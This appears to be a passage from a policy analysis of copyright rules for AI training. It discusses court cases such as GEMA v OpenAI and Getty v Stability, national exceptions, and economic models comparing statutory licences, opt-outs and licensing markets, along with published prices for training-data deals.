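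Szpunar believed that his approach would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, since chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this using a fact from the opinion itself, which is that Google's crawlers collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may lose visibility in search, which makes its right to refuse worth much less. In the earlier example, the newspaper lost nothing by refusing a deal and could get a fee of 10. If it also lost search traffic worth 8 by refusing, the fee would fall to 6 with equal bargaining power. If the lost traffic were worth 20, the fee would fall to zero. Schrepel also counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source, and notes that the opinion cites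 none of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between publishers and AI companies since 2020.

The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by early December 2026. Even if the judges adopted it in full, they would leave the training questions unanswered. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending before the Court, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

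### Whether a trained model contains copies

A mining exception covers copies made to analyse works. If the finished model also contains a work, meaning that anyone can extract it, the developer may need a further defence. In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached different conclusions within a week of each other about whether a model contains the works it was trained on.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court found that two versions of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that such memorisation is a reproduction under copyright law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. It rejected the mining exception as a defence because storing a lyric in a model goes further than analysing it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and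 to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also ordered disclosure and left the amount of damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*.

The ruling is better read as covering only works that a model has memorised, because the court was dealing with memorised lyrics and most works in a training set leave no copy that anyone can extract. On that reading, GEMA can demand payment for famous songs, which are easy to memorise because they appear on many websites, but an obscure songwriter gets nothing. EIP reads the ruling more broadly, as a sign that training can fall outside the mining exception altogether. The Swiss firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. The case is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer it to the Court of Justice.

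Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. English law has no exception for commercial training, so Getty would have had a strong claim if Stability had trained the model in England. But by the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Copying photographs on servers abroad does not infringe British copyright, even if a British company does it and the photographs belong to a British agency.

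That left a claim of secondary infringement, under a rule designed for goods such as pirated discs. A person breaks this rule by importing or dealing in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, explains that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its parameters did not reproduce Getty's images.

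On appeal, Getty relies on a rule in the British statute that treats an imported article as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* describes the crux of Getty's case as the claim that Stability would have infringed by copying the photographs during training if it had made Stable Diffusion in Britain. This argument doesn't require the model to contain the photographs. If the Court of Appeal agrees, the British rule on training would apply to any model brought into the country, wherever it was trained. Smith gave permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, in the trade journal *Press Gazette*). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

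### Japan, the United Kingdom and China

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows any necessary use of a work if the purpose is not for people to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article names data analysis as one such use. Companies may rely on the exception, and rightsholders cannot opt out. It does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. As an example of such harm, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs cited copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, in guidance from 2024. A developer that deliberately trains a model to reproduce the expression in particular works also loses the exception, because users would enjoy that expression. The agency treated retrieval separately from training, as Szpunar later did, and did not think Article 30-4 covered a system meant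 to show users parts of the retrieved text.

Section 29A of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows computer analysis only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers fiercely opposed it, and Parliament then required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI by March 2026. In that report the government no longer backed its proposal and did not offer another, so the strict rule remained. The rule has little effect on models that developers train abroad, as Getty found.

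China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and commercial training is not on the list. The government's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign ones, but not to models that a company only develops or uses internally. They don't specify whether unlicensed training is itself an infringement, and court cases have mostly been about outputs. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, because its service generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. An award that small does little to change how developers train. The court did not order the company to remove Ultraman from any training data,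 since the company was using somebody else's model.

### Training in one country and selling in another

Suppose a developer trains a model in a permissive country and sells access to it in a strict one, where a newspaper has the right to refuse the use of its articles for training.

1. The developer copies the newspaper's archive onto servers in the permissive country. That country's law governs the copying and allows it.
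2. It then runs the finished model. If the servers are abroad, nothing but answers enters the strict country. If the developer runs the model on local servers or lets local people download it, a court there may ask, as in Munich and London, whether the model is itself a copy.
3. A user in the strict country gets an answer. Local law governs that answer, but the answer infringes only if it reproduces protected expression.

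The newspaper's right to refuse training is then worth nothing against this developer. In the earlier example, where the archive raised a model's earnings from 80 to 100, the foreign developer keeps all 100. A developer in the strict country is worse off, but it can move its training abroad. If moving costs 3, the developer can earn 97 without the newspaper's agreement. That leaves only 3 to split evenly, so the newspaper gets 1.5 instead of 10. A strict training rule therefore can't raise more from a developer than moving its training would cost, and the burden falls mostly on local start-ups and others that can't easily move. How many developers move for this reason is an empirical question.

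### Ways to close the gap

A country can make access to its market depend on how a developer trained its model. Suppose a strict country brings in 15 of a foreign developer's 100 in revenue and bars any model trained on a local newspaper's archive without permission. Without a deal, the developer can drop the archive and earn 80 across all countries, or keep it, leave the strict country and earn 85. It would leave, so a deal is worth 15 and the newspaper can get half of that, 7.5. If the country brought in only 2, the newspaper could get 1. This approach works for a market the size of the EU but hardly at all for a small country acting alone.

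Under recital 106 of the AI Act, every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. But a recital is explanatory and cannot create a duty by itself, and the binding article only requires companies to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A developer that trains in Nevada could argue that EU copyright law does not apply to copying there.

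Local users bear the risk that the developer leaves. If hundreds of owners together demand more than 15, the developer does better to withdraw. Peukert cites an American estimate that consumer surplus is more than ten times the industry's revenue. At that ratio, users in this market could lose more than 150 in a dispute over 15. The ratio is a rough guide to any single country, and a rival might replace part of the service, but users could easily lose more than the newspapers stood to gain.

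A developer might also stay but train its model without the local material. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) warns that countries with restrictive rules will go without models that understand their own language and culture. The risk is greatest for small languages, where sales are too low to pay for many licences. It is smaller where customers care about local knowledge, because a developer that can't sell a model without that material has good reason to pay for it.

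A second legal device is to treat the model itself as a copy, which covers models brought into the country as files. The Munich order's wording about infrastructure in Germany suggests that a developer can avoid this by running the model abroad. Users who want the file itself cannot avoid it, such as a hospital that keeps patient data on its own computers or a start-up that adapts an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run). Under the Munich court's reasoning, they could be holding infringing copies of song lyrics they have never seen. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in Like Company could push Europe towards AI that non-European multinationals offer only as a service, without solving how creators consent or get paid. Treating models as copies could easily produce that result.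 Getty's version would go further than the German one, because it would make importing a model unlawful even if the model had memorised nothing.

Liability for outputs applies wherever the users are, and treats foreign and local developers alike. It is also the hardest to escape, because moving servers abroad does not change where a developer's customers are. Developers would have to pay for licences or block answers that come too close to protected works. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* lists output filters, licensing and retraining as possible responses to the German ruling. Local users would get more refusals, including some for quotations that the law allows, but they would keep the service and could still ask about facts. The weakness for rightsholders is that most of what a model gains from a work never appears in a recognisable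 answer. To be paid for that, they would need a charge on local sales that applies wherever the training took place. The levy under discussion in the EU or the mandatory licence that India has proposed could be designed this way.

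## Free use, opt-outs, licences and statutory licences compared

A charge on local sales would be a form of statutory licence, because creators would be paid but could not refuse the use of their work. Peukert uses an economic model to compare a statutory licence with three other rules: a free exception that nobody can opt out of, an exception with an opt-out, and a licensing market, where developers need the rightsholder's agreement first. He finds that the statutory licence performs best and the exception with an opt-out, which resembles current EU law, performs worst.

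### How works become value

In Peukert's model, the most that any user would pay for AI depends on the works it learned from. With slightly simplified notation,

A = σ^γ × S × μ^m,

where A is that highest valuation and S is the stock of existing works. Coverage, σ, is the share of the stock that developers may use, and γ sets how much the gaps hurt. Freshness, μ, measures how well the flow of new works keeps the stock up to date, and m sets how much users care about that.

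Suppose the stock is 1,000 works and 1.5 percent of it goes stale each period. Fifteen new works then keep it fully fresh, so μ is 1. If creators make only 12, μ falls to 0.8. Peukert sets m at 0.5, so A falls by about 11 percent. A is more sensitive to missing works, because he sets γ at 2.88. Losing 2 percent of the stock lowers A by almost 6 percent, and losing 10 percent lowers it by about 26 percent.

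### Who pays a royalty

Creators receive a share r of developers' revenue. Users buy less as the price rises, along a straight demand line with slope B, and a parameter κ between 0 and 1 measures how competitive the AI market is. Price and quantity are

p = A(1 − κ)/(1 − κr) and Q = (A/B) × κ(1 − r)/(1 − κr).

With A and B both 1 and κ at 0.8, a 10 percent royalty has these effects:

| | No royalty | 10% royalty |
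|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.200 | 0.217 |
| Quantity | 0.800 | 0.783 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.320 | 0.306 |
| Developer's profit | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| Creators' royalties | 0 | 0.017 |
| Total | 0.480 | 0.476 |

Users and the developer together lose 0.021, of which creators receive 0.017. The rest is lost because some users stop buying. Users bear about two thirds of the loss. In these formulas a royalty shrinks consumer surplus and profit by the same percentage (4.3% here), so whoever started with more loses more. The users' share of the loss is κ/(2 − κ). Peukert's conclusion that end users pay for most of the royalty therefore holds only if κ is above two thirds. When κ is 0.5, which gives the price a monopolist would charge without a royalty, users bear only a third.

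The royalties go into a pool, which pays for administration and new works. Some creators would carry on without any royalty, so the pool only has to cover the cost of the works that would otherwise not be made. Once enough new works are being made to keep the stock fresh, a higher royalty raises prices without increasing A. The best royalty is therefore the lowest one that brings the flow of new works back to that level.

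### The yearly totals

Peukert fits the model to the American market. He takes users' surplus, about $97 billion a year, from an experiment that offered people real money to give up AI for a time. He sets κ at 0.988, which makes developers' American revenue about $2.25 billion. For the drop in new works, he uses a study of the photo site Unsplash, where uploads fell by 21 percent.

| Billions of dollars a year | Users | Developers | Creators, net | Administration | Total |
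|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 96.7 | 2.3 | almost 0 | 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 3.8 | 84.6 |
| Free exception | 77.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-out | 72.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 73.9 |

The totals come from Peukert, and the split between users and developers under the two exceptions follows from his formulas. The figures for creators are net of the cost of the additional works. Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion, spend nearly all of it on those works and keep $3 million.

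The statutory royalty that Peukert calls modest is small compared with users' surplus, but his totals imply that it amounts to about half of developers' revenue. The royalty has little effect on users because, in this calibration, competition keeps the price at about 1 percent of the most any user would pay. The royalty roughly doubles that price but reduces use by only about 1 percent. Elsewhere in the study, Peukert cites American revenue of $7 billion, and the royalty would be about a quarter of that.

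### Why the licensing market scores badly

Replacing the licensing market with a statutory licence would take about $32 billion a year from creators and give users about $42 billion more. This comparison values a dollar equally whether it goes to a user or a songwriter. Anyone who thinks creators deserve a share of what their existing works earn, whether or not it leads to new ones, could reasonably prefer the licensing market despite its smaller total. Peukert replies that bargaining power for rightsholders costs everyone else more than rightsholders gain. If rightsholders had all the bargaining power, creators would net $43.0 billion, but users' surplus would shrink to $25.0 billion and the total to $63.6 billion.

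Peukert's main practical argument against licensing markets is that developers could not find and pay millions of owners, so many works would be missing from the training data. Only about 7 in 10,000 rightsholders in the LAION image collection had opted in to training, but nobody was offering to pay them. In the calibrated licensing market, the royalty takes about 97 percent of developers' revenue, and at that rate Peukert's own participation formula implies that practically every owner would agree. Missing works therefore explain almost none of the market's disadvantage against the statutory licence. The market does worse because the royalty makes AI more than 20 times as expensive as it would be without one, and use falls by about a quarter.

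Equal bargaining power leads to such a high royalty because a developer in a very competitive market gives up little by agreeing to it. Customers, who take no part in the negotiation, pay most of the cost. The calculation also treats creators as one group, although ten newspapers with similar archives would undercut each other. Dai and colleagues expect a dominant developer to push creators' pay down. Lower fees would make AI cheaper, but fewer owners would agree and the gaps in the data would return. The real total could therefore be well above or below $84.6 billion.

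The published totals also appear to subtract administration twice. At Peukert's overhead of 10 percent, a cost of $3.8 billion implies about $38 billion in royalties. Subtracting that cost and the $2.2 billion for new works leaves creators with about $32 billion, the figure he reports. But his total of $84.6 billion for the licensing market is correct only if the $3.8 billion is subtracted again. Subtracting administration only once raises that total to about $88.4 billion and reduces the statutory licence's lead from $14.2 billion to $10.6 billion.

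The model probably undervalues opt-outs as well. About 2 percent of rightsholders had opted out of LAION, and the model treats their works as unavailable to everyone. Under EU law, however, an owner who opts out can still sell a licence, and owners of the most valuable archives have the most reason to do so. The model's heavy penalty for small gaps in the data is also hard to reconcile with evidence, which Peukert himself cites, that extra data improve an AI system less and less.

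### When free use comes out best

The statutory licence's lead over free use depends on other assumptions. Changing one at a time in Peukert's formulas gives approximate turning points:

| Assumption | Calibrated value | Free use comes out best |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of fresh works (m) | 0.5 | below about 0.05 |
| Cost of restoring the flow | $2.2 billion a year | above about $19 billion |
| Share of royalties lost to administration | 10% | above about 90% |

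Administration seems to be the smallest problem. The 10 percent figure is an average across 19 of the 163 European royalty-collecting societies that Peukert identified, and most of the 19 are large organisations for music or printed text. Administering payments to people who write web pages could cost several times as much and still be the smallest problem.

The $2.2 billion cost of new works is much less secure, because it is not an estimate of what writers, reporters or musicians would need. When the stock is complete and fresh, the first formula makes A equal to S. The calibration therefore sets the stock at about 404 because users' highest valuation is about 404, and nobody has counted the works. Each unit costs $1.64 to replace, which is a 2011 estimate for producing a song, adjusted for inflation. Multiplying 404 by the 1.5 percent that goes stale, by $1.64 and by the 21.4 percent shortfall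 gives about 2.1, which the study in effect treats as billions of dollars. A different unit for the stock would have given a different cost.

Peukert also mismatches time periods, deriving the 1.5 percent from monthly periods but comparing the resulting cost with a year of consumer surplus. If the missing works cost $2.2 billion every month, the yearly cost is about $26 billion, which is past the turning point. On the same formulas, a statutory licence that paid this cost would be worth about $69 billion, less than the $79.8 billion from free use. Peukert stresses that his numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, and his online tool lets readers enter their own. Until somebody measures the cost of additional creative work, the calibration can't show whether free use or a statutory licence is better.

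Even if $2.2 billion were the right cost, the pool would have to be bigger. The $2.2 billion covers only works that would not exist without a royalty, and no authority can tell which those are. About 79 percent of the new works would appear anyway. If every new work earned the same payment, and the payment had to cover the full cost of making one, creators would need roughly $10 billion. They would keep about $8 billion of that instead of almost nothing, and users would pay for it. If creators don't respond to money at all, a royalty adds no new works, and free use is better whatever the royalty rate.

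A single royalty rate would have to suit fields that differ in how much AI needs fresh works. Peukert reports that data for recommending news articles lose half their value in 17 hours, while a language model's general knowledge takes three to five years to do so. A chatbot can also retrieve today's news without training on it, and can improve at mathematics by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

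In the model in Yang and Zhang's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2024), each creator decides whether to make a work by hand, make it with AI or make nothing, and only good human work improves the next AI model. Extra data helps much less as AI models get better. In the paper's numerical version, the amount of data that raises an AI model's quality from 0.50 to 0.75 then raises it only to 0.875. When plenty of unused older work remains, free use is best for everyone, because developers can improve their AI models without paying for it. When little remains, free use can slow AI's progress, because too few people make the new works it needs.

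Yang and Zhang treat video generation as a case where training data are plentiful. Language models are closer to the case where data are scarce, since developers have already used most of the existing text. When data are scarce, a government should require higher payments from developers if it mainly wants better AI than if it mainly wants consumer surplus. This contradicts the usual argument that paying creators holds AI back.

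Peukert argues that competition makes royalties less harmful, and his formulas support this. To provide $2.4 billion for creators and administrators, users and developers together give up about $2.5 billion when κ is 0.988, and about $2.9 billion when competition is weaker and κ is 0.8. But competition also shrinks the revenue that the royalty comes from, so the rate has to be about 50 percent of revenue in the first case and only about 7 percent in the second. The formulas leave out the cost of answering requests, which in reality takes up much of that revenue. A developer with high computing bills could not hand over half of its sales without raising prices steeply.

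Peukert also takes technical progress as given. He expects the ranking to hold unless royalties discourage innovation very strongly. In his calibration they could hardly do so, because developers earn slightly more under the statutory licence than under free use. That result depends on every developer paying. If customers can switch to an open-weight model or a foreign service that doesn't pay the royalty, the developers who do pay can't raise their prices, and they pay the royalty with money they would have spent on research.

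Governments have been slow to adopt a ranking. The UK Government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illustrates the costs and benefits of the options on which the government consulted. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* lists these as the present law, a stricter licensing requirement, a broad exception and a narrower one, and notes that the government deliberately chose no preferred option. None is a statutory licence. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, the European Parliament, which had commissioned Peukert's study, called for voluntary collective licensing in March 2026. A statutory licence may still come up when the European Commission reviews the 2019 copyright directive.

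### Training first and paying for harm later

Gans thinks the best rule depends on whether developers and rightsholders can negotiate before training. They can do so for what he calls small models, which draw on identifiable works. Examples are a chatbot that answers questions about one television series and a retrieval system built on one publisher's archive. In his analysis, full copyright always does better than free use for these models because it encourages better content.

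Large models train on so much of the web that nobody can say beforehand which works will matter or whose sales will suffer. With no negotiation, full copyright keeps the works out of training, and free use is better if

γ > ρ²/(2(1 − ρ)).

Here γ is the training benefit (not the γ in Peukert's formula) and ρ is average leakage, or how often users get content through the AI instead of buying it. Free use is better if the training benefit is above 0.025 when leakage is 0.2, above 0.25 when leakage is 0.5, and above 1.6 when leakage is 0.8. Gans thinks the same condition explains why nobody charges an economics teacher for what she learned from textbooks, since her teaching takes few sales from those books.

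He then proposes a rule that does better than both. Developers may train on everything, and afterwards any creator whose losses exceed a threshold can claim the lost profit. The table compares the three rules for a training benefit of 0.5, average leakage of 0.2 and a threshold of zero, which lets every harmed creator claim.

| | Full copyright | Free use | Training allowed, harm paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
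| Quality of works | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Quality of AI | 1.000 | 1.100 | 1.125 |
| Creators' profit | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Developer's profit | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.631 |

Under Gans's rule, creators invest as much as under full copyright because damages make up for their lost sales, and the developer can still learn from every work. In this example, better training data earns the developer an extra 0.0125, which exactly covers the damages it pays, so its profit is the same as under free use. If leakage were 0.8, free use would fall to 0.535, below full copyright, while Gans's rule would reach 0.650. In other cases, damages that large could exceed a developer's profit, and the rule works only if the developer can afford to stay in business.

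Gans and Peukert also disagree about who ends up paying. In Gans's model, everyone values AI equally and the developer charges exactly that value, so damages come out of the developer's profit. In Peukert's model, users keep almost all of the value and therefore pay almost all of the royalty. The estimate that users' surplus is more than ten times the industry's revenue fits Peukert's assumption better, at least at 2025 prices.

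Gans's rule compensates creators for sales they lose to the AI, but not for making the AI better. When the benefit to AI is counted, the best quality for works in the example is 0.625, but creators choose 0.250. The rule also covers only customers who get a creator's content through the AI. A novelist who loses readers to AI-written books that copy nothing would have no claim unless the law also counted market dilution.

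Somebody also has to prove the harm and trace it to training. In a later version of the paper, Gans acknowledges that calculating damages afterwards may be costly. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a possible test, which treats an output as derived from a work if the model could not have produced it without that work in its training data. The test suits a distinctive character or song but works badly for news and genre fiction, because a model that had never seen one report or romance could usually have learned the same things from the others. Each author would then fail the test, even if the developer needed their works as a group to build the model.

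## What training data sell for and why most creators receive little

Developers have begun to pay for some training data, although courts have not settled whether they must. The biggest known deals bring a media company or platform tens of millions of dollars a year. The best-documented offer to individual authors was $2,500 per book, and most creators have had no offer.

### Known prices

Most prices are secret. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public-relations trade site, lists more than 40 deals but gives dollar figures for about one in five. Most of those figures are press estimates that at least one party to the deal has not confirmed. Book publishers have disclosed more.

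| Seller and buyer | Date | Price | What the buyer gets | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years | Articles from its American, British and Australian titles | Press estimate |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archives for training, current news for AI products | Press estimate |
| Reddit, Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Forum posts for training and search | Press estimate |
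| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year for several years | Articles and recipes for training and for products such as Alexa | Press estimate |
| Indian Express Group, OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year | Not reported | Press estimate |
| Wiley, several developers | Fiscal 2025 | $40 million in total | Mainly books | Disclosed |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per book for up to three years | Selected older non-fiction for training | Offer to authors; the press named the buyer |

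Both News Corp estimates come from the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. The *Journal*'s figure for Meta is a maximum, so the actual payments may be lower. Scott Purcell, who co-founded an independent Australian publisher, says other publishers misread News Corp's deal with OpenAI as a benchmark when it is an exception (AdNews, *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026). Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, similarly thinks the market for training licences is largely limited to well-known news sources and to companies such as Getty Images that can supply a great deal of content at once (The European, *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, 2026).

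Wiley, an academic publisher, is the clearest example of how much licensing adds to a company's income. It earned $23 million from AI licences in fiscal 2024 and $40 million in fiscal 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025*. Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* reports that its total AI revenue to date had passed $110 million by the end of fiscal 2026. Wiley therefore earned at least $47 million from AI that year, a little under 3 percent of its $1.677 billion revenue. This income is uneven, with $29 million coming from AI licensing in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 alone, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025).

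People Inc., which publishes *People* and other magazines, reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). It named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors but did not say how much came from the AI licence.

Pictures sell for much less per item than books. Freepik, a Spanish image library, told journalists in 2024 that it had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies for 2 to 4 cents each. At that price, licensing the whole library would bring in $4 million to $8 million per deal. In music, Universal's settlement with Udio and Warner's with Suno in late 2025 both included licences, but the companies did not announce the prices.

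### From training to retrieval

Technology companies' 2025 deals with publishers typically allowed training, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. A year later, buyers were more interested in current articles for retrieval. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who logged the 99 deals, explains that training is fading from them because developers need an archive only when they train a model, but need news every day. A publisher that sells current articles can therefore keep charging.

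Payment is also shifting from flat fees towards fees based on use. People Inc.'s chief innovation officer described its Meta contract as an "all-you-can-eat" deal, but the British newspaper group Reach agreed this year that Amazon would pay according to use (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Yahoo has joined a collective scheme that bases fees on how much of an article an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*). Under that scheme, checking a fact against an article may earn its publisher less than other uses. Payment by use rewards publishers whose articles chatbots often retrieve, but it pays nothing to a novelist whose books improved a model's prose years ago.

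### How much reaches the creator

HarperCollins asked thousands of authors for permission to include their books in its deal and offered them half of the $5,000 for each book. Fortune (2024) reports that the licence would last up to three years. In *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomes the request for separate permission, which some academic presses did not seek, and the limits on what the model may reproduce (200 consecutive words or 5 percent of a book). But the Guild objects to the equal split. It argues that training rights belong to the author, so the publisher should take no more than an agent's fee plus its costs. With a customary 15 percent fee, the author would get $4,250, less the publisher's costs.

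The economist Emily Oster thinks Microsoft was trying to establish $5,000 as the going rate by offering "free money" to writers whose older books no longer earned royalties (Price, 2025, *Microsoft Offers Authors $5,000 to Train AI on Their Books*). These writers give up little by agreeing, and the price they accept may then become the benchmark for books that are worth more. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, was more positive about the amount, saying in Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) that $2,500 per title would be meaningful to an author with ten titles.

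HarperCollins is unusual in stating the author's share. Wiley has said only that it pays copyright holders what their contracts provide, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Wraps Up Divestiture Program, Looks at AI Opportunities* (2024). Newspapers usually own what their staff write, so they collect the fee themselves. Google pays $60 million a year for forum posts to Reddit, not to the people who wrote them. Even a generous split would not give them much, because about 73 million people used Reddit each day at the end of 2023, and the full sum comes to roughly 82 cents a year for each of them.

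### Work written to order

Developers pay far more for material they commission than for existing work. They hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write difficult questions, model answers and marking schemes. Mercor, which recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that they earned more than $85 an hour on average. According to press reports that month, former investment bankers working on OpenAI's financial models earned $150 an hour.

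In about 29 hours, an expert paid $85 an hour would earn the $2,500 that HarperCollins offered for a whole book. The book took much longer to write, but its author has already done the work and can still sell the book to readers. An expert can decline the job, so the fee has to cover her time. Developers also ask experts for what their models lack, whereas one more book on a familiar subject may improve a model very little. The experts usually sign over all rights in what they write, so they earn nothing more if it turns out to be valuable.

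### Why a dominant buyer pays too little

Training data has many sellers and few buyers. The Reuters Institute describes a fragmented news industry facing a handful of very rich companies, and cites an observation that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. OpenAI has since signed more than one publisher in some countries. Everything-PR's tracker shows it signing two Indian newspaper groups in September 2026 and adding two French media groups to *Le Monde* in November.

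Dai and colleagues use a monopsony to explain how buyer power affects creative work. The developer sets the price, and creators decide how much effort to put in. Consider one creator whose work has nothing in common with anyone else's. Each unit of effort, h, adds 1 to the value of the model, and the creator's total cost is (c/2)h². The best outcome for the two of them together maximises

h − (c/2)h²,

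which means that effort should rise until the cost of one more unit, ch, equals the 1 that it adds. The ideal effort is therefore 1/c.

If the developer offers a price p per unit, the creator stops when ch equals p, so she supplies p/c. To get effort h, the developer must offer a price of ch for every unit and spend ch² in total. Its profit is

h − ch²,

which is highest when h is 1/(2c). The developer buys half the ideal effort and pays 0.5 for units that are each worth 1 to it.

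Suppose c is 0.1. The ideal effort is then 10 units, but the developer buys only 5, at 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5. A sixth unit would be worth 1 to the developer and cost the creator only 0.55 to make. But to get it, the developer would have to pay 0.6 for each of the six units, which would raise its bill to 3.6. That increase of 1.1 is more than the sixth unit is worth, so the developer stops at five. The developer earns 2.5 and the creator earns 1.25 after her costs, for a combined gain of 3.75. At the ideal effort they could have shared 5, so a quarter of the possible gain is lost.

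The result applies only to work that a creator has yet to make, since a low price for an existing archive only shifts money from the creator to the developer. Real sellers also have more than one possible buyer. News Corp, for example, has licensed its articles to OpenAI, Meta and Apple. The model assumes that the developer can observe effort and pay for it. Dai and colleagues think this is realistic when the developer can check quality, for instance by running tests on a programmer's code. The assumption fits made-to-order data better than novels.

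### What other people's data give away

One person's data often reveal much of what another's would. A developer that has the purchase histories of a thousand young parents can predict fairly well what the next one will buy, even if she doesn't sell hers. Economists call this a data externality because each sale affects people who had no part in it. Earlier privacy research, which Dai and colleagues draw on, found that this leads people to sell too much of their data, since none of them considers what a sale reveals about others.

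The overlap also lowers the price. Suppose two reporters cover the same town council. Each reporter's work alone would add 30 to a model's value, and both together would add 40. Once the developer has one set of reports, the other adds only 10. If the developer expects both reporters to sell, neither can get more than 10, so together they receive at most 20 for reports worth 40. If their reports had nothing in common, the two sets would be worth 60, and each reporter could ask for up to 30. The ten newspapers with similar archives faced a more severe version of this problem.

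How much credit each reporter gets depends on how contributions are measured. Removing one reporter's reports and checking how much worse the model gets credits each reporter with 10, which leaves half of the total value of 40 unassigned. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what a contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could arrive. Each reporter adds 30 when first and 10 when second, so each gets credit for 20 and the credits add up to 40.

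Calculating exact Shapley values is impractical for large collections. Twenty works can form more than a million combinations, and the calculation would need the model's performance on each one. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Influence functions, another technique, approximate how a model would change if one item were missing from its training data, without retraining the model. Better measurement would help divide a pool of money fairly, but it would not oblige a developer to pay 20 to a reporter whose refusal would cost the developer only 10.

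### The originality penalty

The dominant buyer in this model underpays original creators the most, so their effort falls short of the ideal by the largest proportion. Dai and colleagues measure originality by how little a creator's work depends on a trend or bias common to everyone. An entirely original creator, like the single creator above, puts in half of the ideal effort.

When everyone follows the trend equally, the value of the data in their model simplifies to

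V = H/(1 + aH),

where H is the creators' total effort and a measures how much their work has in common. The first reports on an event are valuable, and later ones add less and less. With a large number of creators, N, the value of one more unit of effort is close to 1/(a²H²), and its cost is cH/N. Setting these equal gives the ideal:

H³ = N/(ca²).

For the developer, the expense of an extra unit is twice the creator's cost, as it was with a single creator, so the developer chooses

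H³ = N/(2ca²).

Actual effort is about 0.79 times the ideal level (the cube root of one half). The developer gains little by paying these creators less, because the ideal effort from each of them is already so small.

Original creators still earn a much higher price than similar creators, so the word "penalty" can mislead. With 1,000 similar creators, c at 0.1 and a at 1, the developer pays each of them about 0.0016 per unit of effort and pays the original creator 0.5. High pay for scarce expertise is therefore not evidence against the theory. Testing the theory would require estimating how much more original work developers would buy if they had no power over the price, and published deals do not contain that information.

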